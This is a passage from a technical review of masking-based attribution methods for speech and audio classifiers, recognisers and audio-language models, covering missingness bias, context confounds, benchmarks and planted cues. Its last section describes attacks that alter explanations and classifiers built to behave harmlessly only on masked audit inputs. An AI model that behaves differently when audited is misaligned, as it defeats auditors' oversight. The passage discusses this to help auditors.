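Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly reports a tumour in a brain scan. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

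Their method, MCal, collects the model's raw scores z for many masked inputs and fits a correction:

corrected scores = Wz + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets, one for each class. Fitting sets W and b so that the corrected output for a masked input is as close as possible to the model's original output for the complete input. The problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The bias grows with the amount of masking, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing input.

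Missingness bias is the difference between how often the model chooses each class on masked and on complete inputs, measured here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies match. On one collection of medical images, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling with the average pixel value reduced it only to 0.097 and making the network ignore the masked patches only to 0.150. On one collection of medical tables, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while retraining reduced it to about 0.006. Retraining gave the best result on the brain scans.

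Matching answer frequencies is a modest goal, since a model that wrongly changes ten answers in each direction still scores a perfect 0. But LIME and Shapley explanations of the brain scans also improved, because the regions they ranked highest better preserved the original answer when everything else was masked. Like training on masked inputs, the correction aims to restore the original answer even when the mask has removed the evidence for it, so it could hide some real effects.

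The tests covered images, text and tables, but not audio. For a detector with one keyword, the correction would be wz + b, with a single weight and a single offset. If w is positive, this can't change which 300 ms window has the highest score, because every window of that width gets the same correction. It could still make a 200 ms window comparable with a 600 ms one, since they would get different corrections for the different amounts of silence they leave. With all 67 keywords, the correction has 4,556 parameters to fit and can also account for silence raising some keywords' scores more than others. Fitting it requires no labelled word times, only the detector's raw scores for complete and masked recordings.

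## How surrounding context misleads masking

Masking can point to an unexpected word even when the fill causes no problems. When Olaleye and colleagues used masked-in to locate "ocean", the best window usually fell on "surfer". For each keyword, they took the 20 test recordings with the highest detection scores and noted which word the best window fell on. They published the most common words for 16 of the 67 keywords, and the table shows the results for eight of those 16.

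| Keyword | Most common choice | Times chosen, out of 20 | Times the search chose the keyword itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ocean" | "surfer" | 11 | 0 |
| "air" | "snowboarder" | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| "swimming" | "pool" | 16 | 3 |
| "ball" | "soccer" | 9 | 5 |
| "dogs" | "three" | 8 | 1 |
| "car" | "race" | 7 | 2 |
| "pool" | "pool" | 18 | 18 |
| "soccer" | "soccer" | 20 | 20 |

For "ocean", the other nine choices were "surfboard", "wave", "surfing" and "surface".

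### A wrong location or a correct attribution

All 20 choices are useless to a linguist who wants to hear someone say "ocean", but not all of them are location errors. On average, fewer than half of this detector's top ten recordings for a keyword contain it. If the speaker says "a surfer rides a wave", "ocean" has no correct location, and the mistake was detecting it. In other recordings, the keyword is spoken but the search selects a different word. The top recording for "air" contains "air", but "snowboarder" got a higher masked-in score.

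For an engineer, "surfer" may be the right answer, because training on the image tagger's labels rewards the network for treating the sound of "surfer" as a sign of "ocean". Some of the odder choices support this. For "car", the search chose "race" seven times, "racetrack" twice and "raises" twice. "Raises" has nothing to do with cars, but it sounds like "race", so the detector may have learned that sound as evidence for "car". Olaleye and colleagues suggest something similar about a recording that contains "red scarf", which sounds like the more common "red car".

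The confusions aren't peculiar to masking either. Olaleye found that the Yorùbá detector, which locates words with attention weights, also mixes up related concepts.

Masked-in alone can't establish that the detector relied on "surfer" in the original recording. It shows only that "surfer" surrounded by silence scores higher than any other window surrounded by silence. The counts also leave out the scores, so a best window that scores 0.12, with the next best at 0.11, counts the same as one that scores 0.95.

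An experiment could distinguish the two interpretations by changing the words instead of silencing them. A speech synthesiser would read four versions of a sentence in the same voice, and the detector would score each one for "ocean". The table shows the scores we'd expect from three kinds of detector.

| Sentence | Relies on "ocean" | Relies on "surfer" | Accepts either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The surfer painted the ocean" | High | High | High |
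| "The dancer painted the ocean" | High | Low | High |
| "The surfer painted the garden" | Low | High | High |
| "The dancer painted the garden" | Low | Low | Low |

The investigator then runs masked-in on the first sentence. If it points to "surfer", the location is wrong. The attribution is still correct if the four scores show that the detector relies on "surfer", but wrong if they show that it relies on "ocean". The test needs many sentences and voices because "painted" or the voice itself could also affect the score. Replacing "surfer" with "server" would show whether a similar sound is enough.

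### What remains after the mask

Masked-out has a different weakness, because evidence for a silenced word can survive elsewhere in the recording. Neighbouring sounds carry traces of the word, so the vowel at the end of "sandy" may already contain cues to the "b" of "beach".

Silencing a word in the input removes its sound from every vector, but because the encoder's vectors overlap, it also changes the vectors around the word. In the six-layer encoder of Olaleye and colleagues, each vector draws on 59 frames, so silencing a 24-frame word changes 82 vectors, more than a quarter of a three-second recording. The fall in score could therefore come partly from damage to the neighbouring words. The count of 82 is based on the layer widths alone, and the outer vectors may change very little.

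If we blank the vectors of a speech sound instead of the input, real evidence gets through, because the vectors on either side would still hold some of that sound's features. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that vectors encode adjacent sounds in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, three models that learn from speech without transcripts. If a model represents voicing consistently, the vector for "b" minus the one for "d" plus the one for "t" should land near "p". This arithmetic worked for the current sound, and also for the previous and next sounds using only the vector from the middle of the current one. It failed for sounds two places away, although a second analysis found weaker traces of those too.

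### Rebuilding speech that the model never received

These three models learn by predicting hidden stretches of speech from what surrounds them, so they might also fill in a word that we silence. Choi and colleagues tested this by hiding spans of about 205 ms, nearly the length of a typical word. They compared the vectors at the hidden positions with those from the complete recording. In HuBERT and WavLM, the two sets became more alike with every layer. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity peaked at a middle layer and then fell.

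This is direct evidence of filling-in, but it doesn't show that the models recovered the identity of whole words. The test also used the models' own training mask, which covers vectors inside the network, so zeros in the waveform may not trigger the same filling-in.

Two other studies suggest that the repair draws mostly on nearby sound. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured how much of the available context speech models use. Self-supervised models used about as much as a network trained to classify single speech sounds, and less than one trained to classify words. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) looked at sounds that change to resemble their neighbours, as when "clean pan" comes out as "cleam pan". Listeners undo such a change more often when the next sound makes it likely or when the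 meaning of the sentence favours the original word. Wav2Vec2 responded to the next sound but not to the meaning.

An encoder like these is therefore more likely to rebuild the "b" of "beach" from neighboring sounds than to infer the whole word from "surfers" a second earlier. Applying even this conclusion to the keyword detector of Olaleye and colleagues is speculative, because its training never required it to reconstruct hidden speech and none of these experiments tested a detector that returns one score per keyword.

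### Attention pooling moves its weight elsewhere

A detector can also hide a word's contribution without reconstructing anything. The weights in attention pooling add up to 1, so if silencing a segment reduces its weight, the total weight on the other segments must rise.

In an invented example, a detector processes a recording with three segments. Each segment has an attention value, which is the exponential of its match with the keyword, and a weight, which is its attention value divided by the sum of all three. Each segment also has an evidence value, and z is the sum over the segments of weight times evidence. Silence has an attention value of 1 and an evidence value of 0.

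| Segment | Attention value | Evidence | Weight in the full recording | Contribution to z | Weight with "beach" silenced | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "surfers" | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "cross the sandy" | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "beach" | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 1.8 |

"Beach" supplies 2.4 of z's 3.3, but silencing it lowers z by only 1.5 because the contribution of "surfers" doubles. The detection score falls from 0.96 to 0.86. If the weights had not changed, z would have dropped to 0.9 and the score to 0.71.

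The same shift can exaggerate a segment's contribution in masked-in. If we keep only "surfers", its attention value is 3 out of a total of 5, so it again gets a weight of 0.6 and contributes twice as much as it did in the full recording. This might be one reason masked-in points to "surfer" for "ocean". In a real recording, the effect also depends on how many silent time steps share the remaining weight.

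Reweighting can also make z fall by more than the masked word contributed. If "surfers" had an evidence value of −3, silencing "beach" would lower z by 3.3, from 1.5 to −1.8, although "beach" had contributed only 2.4.

An investigator with access to the network can save the weights from the original run and reuse them in the masked run. This measures what a segment contributed under the original weights, while ordinary masking shows what the detector would do without the sound. A large difference between the two results suggests that ordinary masking changed the weights. Transformers apply a softmax of this kind in every attention layer, so similar shifts could occur long before the pooling step, though this is inferred from their design.

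### Masking a model that writes text

A speech recogniser outputs one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the audio and the preceding tokens. Suppose it transcribes a recording as "surfers cross the sandy beach". If we silence the audio for "sandy" and generate a new transcript, the result may be "surfers cross the beach". "Beach" now follows "the" instead of "sandy", so its probability reflects a change in the text as well as in the audio.

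The remedy is to supply the original tokens in both runs, a technique known as teacher forcing. The effect of the mask on token i is then:

log p(token i | original audio, earlier tokens) − log p(token i | masked audio, earlier tokens)

One masked run gives this value for every token in the transcript.

Fixing the tokens leaves out one way that sound affects the output. The sound of "sandy" may have made "beach" more likely only by leading the model to write "sandy" first. With the tokens fixed, "sandy" stays in the text even if we mask its sound, so the formula measures only the direct effect of the sound on each token. Letting the model write freely also captures the indirect effect, but makes it harder to trace.

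Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, turned this idea into a full attribution method for speech recognition and translation:

1. Divide the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy over time and frequency, into 400 to 600 patches of similar energy per second.
2. Mask about half the patches at random, with the earlier tokens fixed, and repeat this 20,000 times.
3. Separately, leave the audio alone and blank random earlier tokens 2,000 times.
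4. After each run, measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
5. Give each patch or token the average divergence over the runs that masked it.

Fucci and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top-ranked parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5% and recording the word error rate, which rises quickly if the ranking is good. The area under the error curve was 92.5 out of 100 for SPES, 71.4 when they masked individual points instead of patches, and 65.0 for an older method based on noise. Measuring only the chosen token's probability, instead of all the probabilities, lowered the SPES result to 87.4. However, the divergence is never negative, so SPES doesn't show whether a sound supported a token or counted against it.

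SPES generally gave higher scores to the audio where the speaker said the word than to the rest of the recording. The scores were scattered for a few tokens, notably punctuation marks and "years". Fucci and colleagues suggest that the model often predicts "years" from a number it has just written. In German translations, "zu" often depended on an earlier "um", which pairs with it to mean "in order to".

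The final SPES scores can't show whether the audio or the text mattered more for a token, because the method rescales the audio scores and the text scores to the same average and spread before comparing them. This removes any difference in their overall size. The unscaled divergences would be more informative.

SPES is also slow. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) needed about 27 hours on one graphics card to explain roughly three hours of English speech, which their smallest model had transcribed in two and a half minutes. They asked whether they could replace SPES with cross-attention weights, which the model already computes to link each new token to the encoder's vectors. In the smallest model, the correlation between these weights and the SPES scores reached only 0.59.

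Papi and colleagues then masked the encoder's vectors instead of the spectrogram, and the correlation rose to 0.75. The difference suggests that the encoder moves some information away from the moment the sound occurred. *Listening with Attention* combines attention weights from several layers and reports that, on Whisper, this localises better than masking stretches of time (0.72 against 0.62 on a normalised scale).

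STAG, which Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What Did the MLLM Hear?*, needs far fewer runs. It explains captions that audio-language models write for everyday sounds, such as a beep or a crying baby. It removes one of ten frequency bands at a time from the whole recording, keeps the caption's earlier tokens fixed and measures how far each token's probability falls, so ten masked runs cover every token. To find the timing, STAG applies the model's output layer to each encoded moment of audio and reads the score for that token. Multiplying the two results gives a map over time and frequency.

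On four collections of labelled sounds, the overlap between STAG's time ranges and the true ones averaged 39% to 54%, which was 8 to 13 points higher than the best of ten other methods. Cascone and colleagues also deleted the regions STAG highlighted for 1,025 sounds. The probability of the words for the deleted sound typically fell to about 40% of its original value, and the sound disappeared from 59.5% of the new captions. But the probability of the words for other sounds also fell, to about 57%, and the deletions removed 37% of the recordings' energy on average. Deleting random regions with the same energy would show how much of the effect was specific to the highlighted regions.

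STAG may be less useful for finding a spoken word. Its masking separates sounds by frequency, which works for a beep over traffic, but two words from the same speaker occupy much the same frequencies. Locating the word in time would then depend almost entirely on the internal scores.

### When the text supplies the word

A model can transcribe some words, such as "years", with little help from the word's own audio. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in six models, including Whisper. The researchers silenced one word or short phrase in each of 8,927 recordings. With the earlier tokens of the correct transcript fixed, they calculated how many times more likely the word or phrase was with its original audio than without it. They called the audio's contribution low if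 this factor was 2 or less.

Depending on the model, 33% to 49% of the correctly transcribed single words fell into the low group. More accurate recognisers didn't consistently depend more on the sound of each word. Granite Speech 4.1 made the fewest errors of the six models, yet 44% of its correct words were in the low group.

Sailor and colleagues then let the models transcribe the altered recordings freely. They sorted the correctly transcribed words and phrases into five equal groups by contribution. In the lowest group, the models still wrote 76% to 83% of the silenced words or phrases, depending on the collection, compared with about 1% in the highest group. This is the clearest evidence that speech recognisers fill in missing words.

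The figure of 33% to 49% probably overstates how many words the models could have written without the sound. A word whose probability drops from 0.99 to 0.50 has a factor of 1.98, so it counts as low even though the model has become much less certain. Words made of several tokens cause another problem, because the fixed text includes the beginning of the silenced word. If silence makes the first of two tokens 3.6 times less likely and leaves the second unchanged, the averaged factor is √3.6, or 1.9, which also counts as low. Free writing avoids the second problem.

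Silencing one word had little effect on most of the others, at least in these models, so overlapping vectors should do limited damage. Only 1.3% of the untouched words at least two places away from the silenced part had a factor above 2, compared with 70% of the silenced words and phrases.

To measure how much the text alone supplies, an investigator can silence the entire recording and keep the earlier tokens. If "years" still has a probability of 0.80 after "twenty", silencing only that word may not lower its probability much further. A small fall is then weak evidence of how clearly the model detected the word in the audio. Lebryk and colleagues made a similar comparison with silence for their masked numbers. When they also cut the recordings down to a short stretch around each number, several models almost stopped recovering it. The wider recording had therefore helped, though cutting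 it removed both the rest of the sentence and most of the speaker's voice.

A model may also fill in the wrong word. In one example from *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020), a recogniser wrote "woman" where the silenced word was "dog", apparently because "woman" was common in the data. In another, it correctly recovered "boy". If an engineer searches such transcripts for keywords, silencing "dog" could make "woman" appear, and masking would then count the sound of "dog" as evidence against "woman".

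Masked-in is even riskier with these models because most of its input is fill. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper often outputs the same few phrases when given non-speech sounds. If one of these phrases contains the keyword, a search for the keyword could succeed on a window in which nobody says it. Running the recogniser on the fill alone would reveal some of these false matches.

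## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the decision

No recording has a label showing which sound a detector relied on, so every test of an attribution needs a substitute for that label. The least demanding substitute is an attribution from a second model that should behave like the first.

### Repeating the analysis on retrained copies

Shen and colleagues borrowed the terms "reliable" and "valid" from psychometrics. A reliable method gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement, and a valid one measures the right thing. They tested only reliability. A method that highlighted the first word of every recording would pass that test perfectly without explaining any of the model's decisions.

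The researchers trained nine copies of one pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 model for each task, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The tasks were to recognise a speaker's gender, to tell 40 speakers apart, and to identify the action, object and location in Fluent Speech Commands. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task.

Shen and colleagues compared the nine copies in pairs, 36 in all. For each pair, they took the top 20% of each copy's attributions in a recording and measured the fraction the two copies shared. If each copy's top 20% contains 20 slices of audio and 12 of them are the same, agreement is 0.6. Agreement between random rankings would be about 0.2.

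Shen and colleagues tested two gradient methods and two masking methods, LIME and leave-one-out. At first, the masking methods silenced 10 ms of audio at a time. Agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of method and task, and LIME often barely beat random rankings. Averaging the scores over each word hardly helped. Agreement became acceptable only when they silenced whole words, and only for the spoken commands.

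This is probably because 10 ms is a small part of a word. Silencing that much of "bedroom" leaves the rest audible, so the score barely changes and chance largely determines the ranking. Averaging many of these small drops doesn't show what would happen to the score if the whole word were silenced at once.

Masking whole words didn't help with gender and speaker identification because a voice's pitch and timbre are present in every word, so the remaining words still identify the speaker. If masking each of ten words lowers the score by about 0.001, trivial differences between two copies can change the words' ranking. In a command, one or two words usually decide the answer, so the copies are unlikely to disagree. Agreement was lower for location than for action and object, which Shen and colleagues suggest may reflect redundant words. It may also be lower because a command such as "pause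 the music" names no room, so the model's answer about location need not depend on any particular word.

The high agreement for commands mostly shows that the copies ranked the same word first, because the top 20% of a five-word command is a single word. The copies could still disagree about the other four.

Poor agreement between copies doesn't prove that a method is wrong. Leave-one-out involves no chance, so running it twice on the same copy gives identical scores. If its scores differ between two copies, the copies must respond differently to the silence. Shen and colleagues assume that copies with the same starting point and nearly perfect accuracy use the same features, but accuracy is weak evidence for that. The three deepfake detectors that Staněk and colleagues studied had similar error rates but relied on different cues. In one fake recording, the attributions peaked on an "s" for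 the first detector, on an "e" for the second, and on the end of a word and the following silence for the third. Those detectors differed in design, so the assumption is safer for copies of one network, but it is still unproven. The copies might also use the same words but react differently to an unfamiliar gap.

A researcher who claims that wav2vec 2.0 recognises commands by their verbs needs to find the same result in other copies of the model, but an engineer investigating one deployed detector doesn't.

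### Comparing attributions with known event times

Bolaños and colleagues used the time of an event as a stand-in for the part of the audio that drove the decision. Their benchmark has five tasks. One network detects the word "little" in audiobook recordings, another detects speech, music or dogs in the sound of online videos, and a third counts the kicks in a sequence of ten drum hits. The Montreal Forced Aligner supplied the times of "little", human annotators had marked the events in the videos, and the drum times were known exactly because the sequences were synthetic.

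For each recording, they fitted a simple model to about 3,000 masked copies. They always divided the audio into 100 ms segments but varied the other settings:

- They masked blocks of one, three or five segments, until 20%, 30% or 40% of the segments were gone.
- They filled the gaps with zeros or random noise.
- They fitted a linear model, a random forest or Kernel SHAP, a linear model that estimates Shapley values.

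The benchmark scores an explanation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen segment inside the event has higher importance than a randomly chosen segment outside it. A random explanation scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

Every method scored well above 0.5 on every task, and nearly 1.0 for "little". The random forest did best throughout, which suggests that the segments interact in ways a linear model misses. Masking with zeros worked better than masking with noise for the three kinds of video sound, but noise worked better for the drums. The same network handled all the video sounds, so Bolaños and colleagues suspect that the best fill depends on the model.

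Kernel SHAP normally forces the fitted model to match the score of a completely masked recording. Bolaños and colleagues dropped this requirement because it made the results much worse. A network's response to a completely masked recording may be a poor guide to how it responds to the other masked copies, which kept most of their audio.

The result for "little" is the best evidence so far that masking can find a spoken word, but an AUC close to 1 is a more lenient standard than placing a single point inside the word. Suppose a ten-second recording has two segments inside "little" and 96 outside it, leaving out two on the boundaries. If five of the outside segments rank above both inside ones, the AUC is still 1 − 5/96, or about 0.95, even though the top-ranked segment is outside the word.

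The benchmark also assumes that the model uses all of the annotated event and nothing else. Bolaños and colleagues doubted that the model uses the whole event, because most of a drum hit's energy comes at the start. When they counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method's AUC rose almost to 1 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Overlong annotations therefore seem to lower the scores without changing the ranking, at least for drums.

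Assuming that nothing outside the event matters is a bigger problem for keyword detectors. Bolaños and colleagues explained only recordings that the model had classified correctly, but a model can classify a recording correctly by relying on sounds outside the keyword. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the attribution is bad or that the detector relies on another sound, such as the word "surfer" when detecting "ocean". A high AUC is easier to interpret, because a method would rarely keep pointing to the annotated word if the detector were using something else. The same reasoning applies to the phoneme tests by Wu and colleagues, who also treated the annotated segment as the right answer.

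Medical imaging has the same problem. Akter et al. (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that a classifier can be highly accurate on brain scans without relying mainly on the tumour. An explanation that overlaps more with the tumour therefore isn't evidence that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

### Planting a cue in the training data

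Researchers can add a cue to the training recordings so that they don't have to guess what a model uses. Bolaños and colleagues added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional speech. A network trained on the altered recordings recognised "happy" with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.761 for one trained on the originals. The improvement shows that the network had learned to use the coughs.

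They then explained the network's decisions using a random forest and masking with zeros. The importance scores separated the coughs from the rest of the audio with an average AUC of 0.92. For one recording, they also explained the decision of the network that had never trained on added coughs. The most important region for that network was the word "great", and the cough had only a little importance. Both networks received the same audio, so a method that simply highlighted loud or unusual sounds would have chosen the cough for both.

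*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* tests subtler cues that occur naturally. For each of five target sounds, the researchers trained one network on clips where the target always occurred with a particular companion sound, such as applause with laughter, and a second network on clips without the companion. They then tested the first network on target clips with and without the companion to see whether it had learned the shortcut.

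To reveal the shortcut, the researchers kept the most important 10% of each clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what remained, and a text model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips as a few recurring sounds. The researchers kept a sound if the descriptions from at least three of the six models supported it. In the table, recall is the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the network classified correctly.

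| Target | Companion | Recall with companion | Recall without it | Companion in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The network learned four of the five shortcuts, and the summaries clearly identified three of them. "Continuous sound" is a vague description of wind, but it would at least prompt someone to listen to the clips. The dog network is an important control because the clips contained clocks, but the network had not learned to use them and its summary didn't mention one.

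This ground truth is more reliable than event times because the drop in recall shows, before anyone computes an attribution, that a network relies on the companion. The drop is an imperfect measure because the clips with and without the companion are different recordings. Even the bird network trained without wind scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips, so those clips were probably easier. Subtracting this from the 0.176 in the table leaves about 0.09 for the wind shortcut, the smallest of the four after the same correction. The weakness of this shortcut may be one reason the summary was vague.

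The method also depends on how well the audio-language models describe isolated fragments. For the applause network trained without laughter, the summary included "explosion", apparently a misidentified burst of clapping, and more models supported "beep" than "applause". Music that stops abruptly can sound like a beep, so the silencing may have created that sound. Captioning randomly chosen fragments would show how often laughter appears simply because it is common in the clips.

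A third way to plant a cause is to alter a recording just enough to change the model's answer. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* did this with a singing detector. When the researchers drew shapes on the spectrogram to make the detector report singing, LIME highlighted the shapes. They then used an algorithm to find slight changes, meant to be imperceptible, that reversed the detector's answer.

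The researchers divided each spectrogram into 20 blocks and used LIME to pick the three most important. They added only the changes in those three blocks to the original recording. If LIME had found the cause, this should usually have reversed the answer again, but it did so in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the direction and type of change. Choosing the blocks with the largest changes worked better for nearly every number of blocks.

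This test is hard and not entirely fair, because LIME silences a whole block, including the music in it, and so ranks blocks by the combined effect of the music and the change. A block with a voice-like guitar could rightly rank high as evidence for singing even if the change added there had no effect. The result still shows that success with an obvious cue, such as a cough or a drawn shape, doesn't guarantee success with a faint one.

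### Event times in audio-language models

*TRACE*, the benchmark by Morais and colleagues, applies the event-time approach to models that answer questions about sound. Its ten-second scenes contain environmental sounds, such as a dog or a slamming door, but no spoken words. A program places about three sounds in each scene over brown noise, a steady rumble, so the time of each sound and the right answer to each question are known. The questions are about whether a sound occurs, how many times it occurs, or the order of the sounds.

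Morais and colleagues estimated a Shapley value for each 500 ms window and compared the values with the times of the target, the sound that the question is about. They used two measures:

attribution mass = attribution inside the target ÷ attribution in the whole scene

density ratio = attribution mass ÷ the target's share of the scene's duration

If a bark lasts two of the ten seconds and receives 30% of the attribution, its mass is 0.30 and its density ratio is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. Morais and colleagues call an answer grounded if the ratio is above 1.

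In the five models tested, 66.6% to 72.5% of wrong answers were grounded. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models usually find the relevant sound and then misinterpret it. Average attribution mass was also similar across the models, ranging from 0.259 to 0.306, although their accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 78.4%.

The table compares wrong answers with all answers. The accuracy figures are for unaltered scenes, and the grounded share of all answers is 100% minus the published ungrounded share.

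| Model | Accuracy | All answers grounded | Wrong answers grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.8% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3% | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 78.4% | 72.4% | 72.5% |

Wrong answers were grounded almost as often as answers in general, so being grounded is a weak predictor of whether an answer is correct. Attribution mass itself is a slightly better predictor. Within each model, a 0.1 increase in the target's mass was associated with 6% to 34% higher odds of a correct answer.

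The standard for "grounded" may also be too easy to meet. The density ratio compares the target with the whole scene, much of which is background noise. In the scenes with overlapping sounds, the background filled 55.4% of the time but received only 20% to 27% of the attribution. The foreground sounds, which filled the other 44.6%, therefore had an average density ratio of 1.6 to 1.8. A model that responded equally to every foreground sound, regardless of which one the question was about, would often count as grounded. Comparing the target's density with that of the other foreground sounds would better test whether the model responded to the right one.

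Morais and colleagues also looked at the direction of each effect. In ordering questions with the correct answer "yes", the target sounds pushed the models towards "yes" when they answered correctly and slightly towards "no" when they didn't. This reversal is partly a result of how Shapley values are calculated, although it looks like a misread sound. The values add up to the difference between the model's margin on the full scene and its margin on silence. If the margin on silence stays the same, the windows must push further towards "no" in total when the model wrongly answers "no" than when it correctly answers "yes".

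In *TRACE*, the clearest evidence of a problem comes from changing the scenes. Morais and colleagues removed a sound, repeated it or reversed the order of two sounds, then worked out the new correct answer. When the correct answer changed, the models changed theirs in only 22.8% to 45.9% of cases. This result doesn't depend on any attribution method. It shows that the models' answers often don't follow the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the models misidentified the sounds or identified them and reasoned badly.

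The attributions are rough because each used 200 runs, enough for fewer than five complete orders of removing and restoring the windows. Morais and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions and don't interpret small differences between models. An engineer explaining a single answer would need more runs.

### When the test uses masking too

Tests with event times and planted cues need special recordings. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work on any recording, but Pastor and colleagues concede that these measures are closely tied to explanations that also come from masking. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) generalizes the criticism, arguing that some measures mainly test how closely an explanation method resembles the measure.

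The infidelity measure is an example of how this can determine which method ranks best. Shanklin and colleagues describe it as the average squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. For masking, the predicted fall is the sum of the silenced words' attributions. The table applies the measure to the earlier detector that accepts either "surfers" or "beach".

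| Words silenced | Actual fall | Fall predicted by leave-one-out | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "surfers" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| "beach" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

If the test silences only one word at a time, leave-one-out has an error of exactly 0 and Shapley values have an error of 0.19. If the test gives all three rows equal weight, the errors are 0.26 for leave-one-out and 0.13 for Shapley values. The detector and the attributions are the same in both tests, so the choice of masks determines which method has the lower error.

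Bolaños and colleagues found such a reversal in practice. They masked the top-ranked segments, measured how far the score fell, and compared the results with the AUC computed against known event times. For the drum recordings, Kernel SHAP was the best method by the masking measure and the worst by the event times. The event times are more convincing here because the task is to count kicks, and the kicks' positions are known from the program that built the sequences.

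Masking measures are also easier to manipulate than measures based on location because they have more adjustable settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) notes that masking measures usually have at least three, while location-based measures have one or none. In speech, an investigator could try several fills, several numbers of words to silence, and both probabilities and log-odds, then publish the combination that favours a preferred method. Fixing these settings before running the test would prevent this.

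A less circular test ranks parts of the audio with one kind of method and checks the ranking with another. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) ranked parts of a recording by an audio-language model's attention and then masked them. With half of each recording masked, accuracy was 0.707 when the masked parts were the most attended, 0.775 when they were chosen at random, and 0.846 when they were the least attended. The random condition serves as a baseline because masking any half of a recording does damage.

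Attributions from masking need a check that doesn't rely on silencing words again. Replacing words with others in the same voice, as in the earlier test with "ocean" and "surfer", would work here too. If replacing the top-ranked word lowers the score much more than replacing a low-ranked one, that supports the ranking with a different kind of change from the one used to produce it.

### Changing the explanation without changing the answer

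All these tests assume that nobody is trying to mislead the investigator. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) dropped that assumption by adding faint noise to 100 recordings from a collection of real and AI-generated songs. The noise was meant to change the explanation of a detector's answer without changing the answer.

Their program adjusts the noise step by step to make the new explanation as different as possible from the old one. It adds a penalty if the noise becomes loud enough to hear over the music and another if the detector's answer changes. The altered songs scored high for sound quality on one automated measure, with medians of 4.15 to 4.89 out of 5. Of the three networks tested, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the easiest to attack.

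Kitłowski and colleagues attacked only Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. They didn't attack any masking method, and their recordings were songs rather than plain speech, so their results don't show whether masking would resist such noise. An attacker with access to the network could try the same approach on leave-one-out by searching for noise that changes the scores of the masked recordings but not the score of the full one.

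The attacks also preserved the predicted class, but not necessarily the score. If the noise lowers the score for "fake" from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction stays the same, but the evidence behind it may have changed, in which case a different explanation would be correct. To show that an explanation is false, researchers would have to compare it with what the network uses after the noise is added, for example by using a planted cue.

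In a different known attack on masking, the model's owner builds the deception into the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes classifiers that are biased on real data but behave harmlessly on the altered inputs these two methods create. The experiments used criminal justice and credit data, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A speech detector could switch its behaviour in the same way by checking for runs of exact zeros. An outside auditor could make the switch harder to trigger by filling the gaps with room noise from the same recording.
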